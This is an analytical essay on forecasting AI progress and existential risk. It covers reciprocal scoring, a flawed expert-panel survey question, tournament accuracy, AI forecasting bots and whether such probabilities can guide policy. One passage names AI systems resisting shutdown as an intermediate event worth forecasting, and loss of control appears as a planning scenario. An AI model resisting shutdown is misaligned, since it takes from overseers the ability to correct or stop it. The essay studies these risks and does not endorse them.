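If forecasters expect the other team to look for the truth, their best strategy is to look for it too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people can settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

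People rewarded for matching each other's forecasts could settle on an inaccurate answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize only if all three answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the group always works hard, as Anna does, they can match her answer only by doing the work themselves.

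Forecasters also have a reason to ignore evidence that they think the other team has missed. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding a piece of evidence, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Organizers can hide who is on which team to stop friends on opposite teams from agreeing on answers in advance.

Karger and colleagues tested the incentives by asking 1,284 people in early June 2021 to forecast outcomes on 30 June, such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned each person to be rewarded for accuracy, for closeness to a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), or by lottery. The median standardized error (lower is better) was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal scoring group and −0.34 for the lottery group. The first two results were statistically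 indistinguishable, and reciprocal scoring clearly beat the lottery.

This is good evidence that the method can replace ordinary scoring when research brings people closer to the answer. It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence, where both teams might share the same mistake. Suppose the best estimate of some risk is 20%, but everyone has read the same reassuring arguments and says 2%, so they all receive perfect scores. Someone who then finds a sound argument for 20% and reports that number will have a squared error of 0.0324, and would score better by reporting 2%.

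Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, add that publishing results makes agreement even easier. The persuasion tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions and then published its medians. Participants in a repeat could start from those medians and adjust them slightly, so the forecasts might converge even if nobody had learned anything.

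In *Improving judgments of existential risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) suggest scoring people's forecasts and also how well they predict which explanations and questions others will find insightful or informative, respectively. This could produce better arguments, although a shared mistake could affect those judgements too.

### The expert panel's three scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel a question that a future panel will judge. Participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then forecast what percentage of panelists would later choose each as the best match for actual progress. The average expert expected 28% to choose slow and 23% to choose rapid.

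Some critics thought the slow scenario assumed too much progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher. One critic, in the discussion under titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, put the chance of this much progress by 2030 well below 0.1%, and worried that the label "slow" would make faster progress seem normal. Given METR's 2026 estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, 0.1% looks far too low for the software part of the scenario, though the robot part is harder to judge.

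One of the panel report's authors replied that a panelist could choose "slow" as the best match for a world with even less progress, and that the question was never meant to cover extreme possibilities, which other survey questions handled better. Other people had complained that the slow scenario had already happened. The reply answers the charge that the question forced experts to predict a lot of progress, but the descriptions may still have affected their answers. The institute could test this by giving some panelists a less demanding slow scenario.

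The more serious objection, which led the institute to correct its report, was that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A candidate who is forecast to win 55% of the vote could have a more than 90% chance of winning. The four forecasters below all expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid", although they disagree completely about AI.

| Forecaster's probability of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected share |
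|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 23% | 23% |
| 10% | 95% | 15% | 23% |
| 25% | 80% | 4% | 23% |
| 50% | 44% | 2% | 23% |

For the forecaster in the second row, the calculation is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 15% = 23%. This forecaster thinks rapid progress is unlikely but expects some panelists to say it happened even if it didn't. The forecaster in the last row thinks rapid progress is as likely as not but expects many panelists to deny it happened even if it did.

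The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute scores the squared error, so forecasters should report the average share they expect. If it scored the absolute error, they should report the median instead, and the second forecaster's answer would fall from 23% to 15%. As titotal points out, few people would work this out during a long survey. One superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question. The 23% is probably a mixture of predicted votes and probabilities, and nobody can separate them now.

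The institute's researchers defended the design because they wanted a question they could score even if experts in 2030 disagreed about which scenario had happened. They also trusted the panel more than any single member. For example, if one panelist would answer "rapid" whatever happened, his prediction of his peers' answers would be more useful than his own answer. They also noted that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's main findings, so an error in one question changed little.

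titotal accepts that some questions should be scorable but would also ask experts directly for the probability of each scenario. With both answers, a reader could tell a person who doubts rapid progress from a person who doubts the panel. A question about a positive transition would need the same pair, because a future panel might disagree about what counts as positive even if it agreed on every fact.

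### The record so far

Some shorter-range forecasts can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the persuasion tournament's 172 questions that had resolved. Superforecasters had given the eventual results on four AI tests an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. In July 2025, AI achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

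Both groups also erred in the opposite direction, expecting technology for capturing carbon dioxide from the air to grow much faster than it did. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no sign that it beat the trend rule.

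The success of the no-change rule shows that a forecasting method can score well without being able to predict rare events. The rule did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. It would also give extinction a probability of zero every year, and would score perfectly in every year that people survived to check it.

People who follow AI closely predicted its near future more accurately. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, examined forecasts that 421 people had made for the end of 2025. Most of the forecasters were fairly new to the field. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three quarters put the chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome above 10%.

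| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is an expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
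| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts were good for most tests but poor for effects on the wider world, which a question about a positive transition is almost entirely about. Forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did. People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so a year of results did little to show whose view of the future was better.

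### AI forecasters

AI systems could soon make many of these forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that bots scored below professional forecasters in Metaculus tournaments for four consecutive quarters, by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and 20.0 points in the second quarter of 2025. It also gives a reason to doubt claims of parity based on testing AI on questions with known answers, which is that the answers can leak into the system's training data or search results.

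The gap between AI and human forecasters has since narrowed. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimates that by July 2026 the best systems would have scored about 31 on a scale where Metaculus's top professionals scored 36. At a gain of about 0.9 points a month, bots would catch up around the end of the year. A bot came third in that spring's Metaculus Cup, behind two humans. Narayanan and Kapoor have predicted that AI will never meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because those events depend so much on chance. Results over the next year or two should test their prediction.

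Even an AI forecaster that predicts elections better than anyone has had no feedback on events like the arrival of superintelligence. Scott Alexander asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, and they gave 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, who gives a 40% chance to a well-designed pause of some kind, did not adopt their view. He suspected that the question was too different from those the systems had proved good at answering. He may be right, but people could use the same argument to dismiss any forecast they dislike.

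### Whether short-range skill carries over

Agreement among accurate forecasters about the long run would be some evidence for their view. No such pattern appeared in the tournament, but skill may still matter for long-range questions. Participants were scored on only 38 questions, and all the groups except the public were similarly accurate, so there was little variation in skill to compare with their beliefs.

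Distinguishing good forecasters from lucky ones takes many questions. If every event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who always says 70% needs about 230 events to have a 95% chance of outscoring one who always says 60%.

Forecasts of rare events are much harder to score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, the better one would need around a trillion to be 95% sure of having the lower Brier score. The number is that large mostly because of luck in which questions each forecaster gets. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. An AI forecaster could answer 100,000 questions, which no person will, so skill at judging rare events may be measurable.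 Question writers would first have to find enough events that are that rare.

The remaining difficulty is that a good record on one kind of question may not carry over to a very different kind. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an excellent record on elections would not be enough reason to believe someone who predicted that aliens would land within a year. Extinction through AI is arguably just as unlike an election. Forecasts of intermediate events, such as whether AI systems resist being shut down or whether governments respond to serious accidents, could help by providing a more relevant record. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that even forecasts of AGI have no resolved cases for measuring calibration. Forecasts of what happens after superintelligence are even further from any resolved case.

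### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with the frequency of small impacts. Extinction through AI has no past cases and no reliable theory, so estimates of it rest only on personal judgement. In the persuasion tournament, the upper quartile of these estimates was 12% among AI experts, at least a hundred times the lower quartile among superforecasters.

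Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't object to such forecasts as research, but they question whether governments can legitimately act on them. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes those people a justification they can examine, and that a number from a forecaster who can't explain it doesn't provide one. Narayanan and Kapoor are more accepting of forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, where forecasters can build up a relevant track record, provided that the definitions aren't too narrow. For example, Metaculus users gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity only by performance in graduate exams.

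Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI is extremely powerful are more likely to study it. This is a reasonable concern, but their argument about scoring is weaker. Some websites use a logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens. They think this encourages an uncertain forecaster to report the top of a range. But forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the average of the probabilities they find plausible, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a note. Someone who finds 0.01% and 1% equally plausible should report about 0.5%. That is half the higher figure and fifty times the lower one, but it is an honest summary of the person's uncertainty.

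Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", a word that different readers will interpret differently. Hickman, who was working at Metaculus, gives the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. In the preceding weeks, commentators variously called an invasion unlikely, a distinct possibility and something that would not happen. Metaculus's community prediction rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. The example shows that numbers can be clearer than words, but it is weaker evidence that anyone can estimate the risk from superintelligence, since wars are far more common and this question resolved within months.

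Numbers can also reveal inconsistencies that a phrase like "very unlikely" would hide, as another of Hickman's examples unintentionally shows. In it, a person puts existential risk from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures are inconsistent, because the attack scenario alone contributes 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the person's stated total.

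Narayanan and Kapoor also published the essay on AI Snake Oil, where Aryeh Englander objected in the comments that uncertainty works in both directions. The two say that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can know what would increase it. They promised to defend the claim in a later essay. Better forecasting methods would not settle who should bear the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who want to restrict people's freedom, but someone who thinks extinction is a real possibility could put it on the companies instead, because extinction, unlike a mistaken restriction, can't be reversed.

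A government can also learn little about what to do from a single probability. A 1% forecast of catastrophe could come from someone who thinks AI is safe, or from someone who thinks it is extremely dangerous but expects governments to control it. If ministers relaxed their controls because of the second person's forecast, they would remove the reason it was low. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how the forecast would change under different policies. They also advise planners to use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, much as armies plan for wars they consider unlikely. Planners then don't have to settle whether the risk is 1% or 3%, but they still rely on rough judgments of probability, such as that a loss of control over AI is much more likely than an alien landing.
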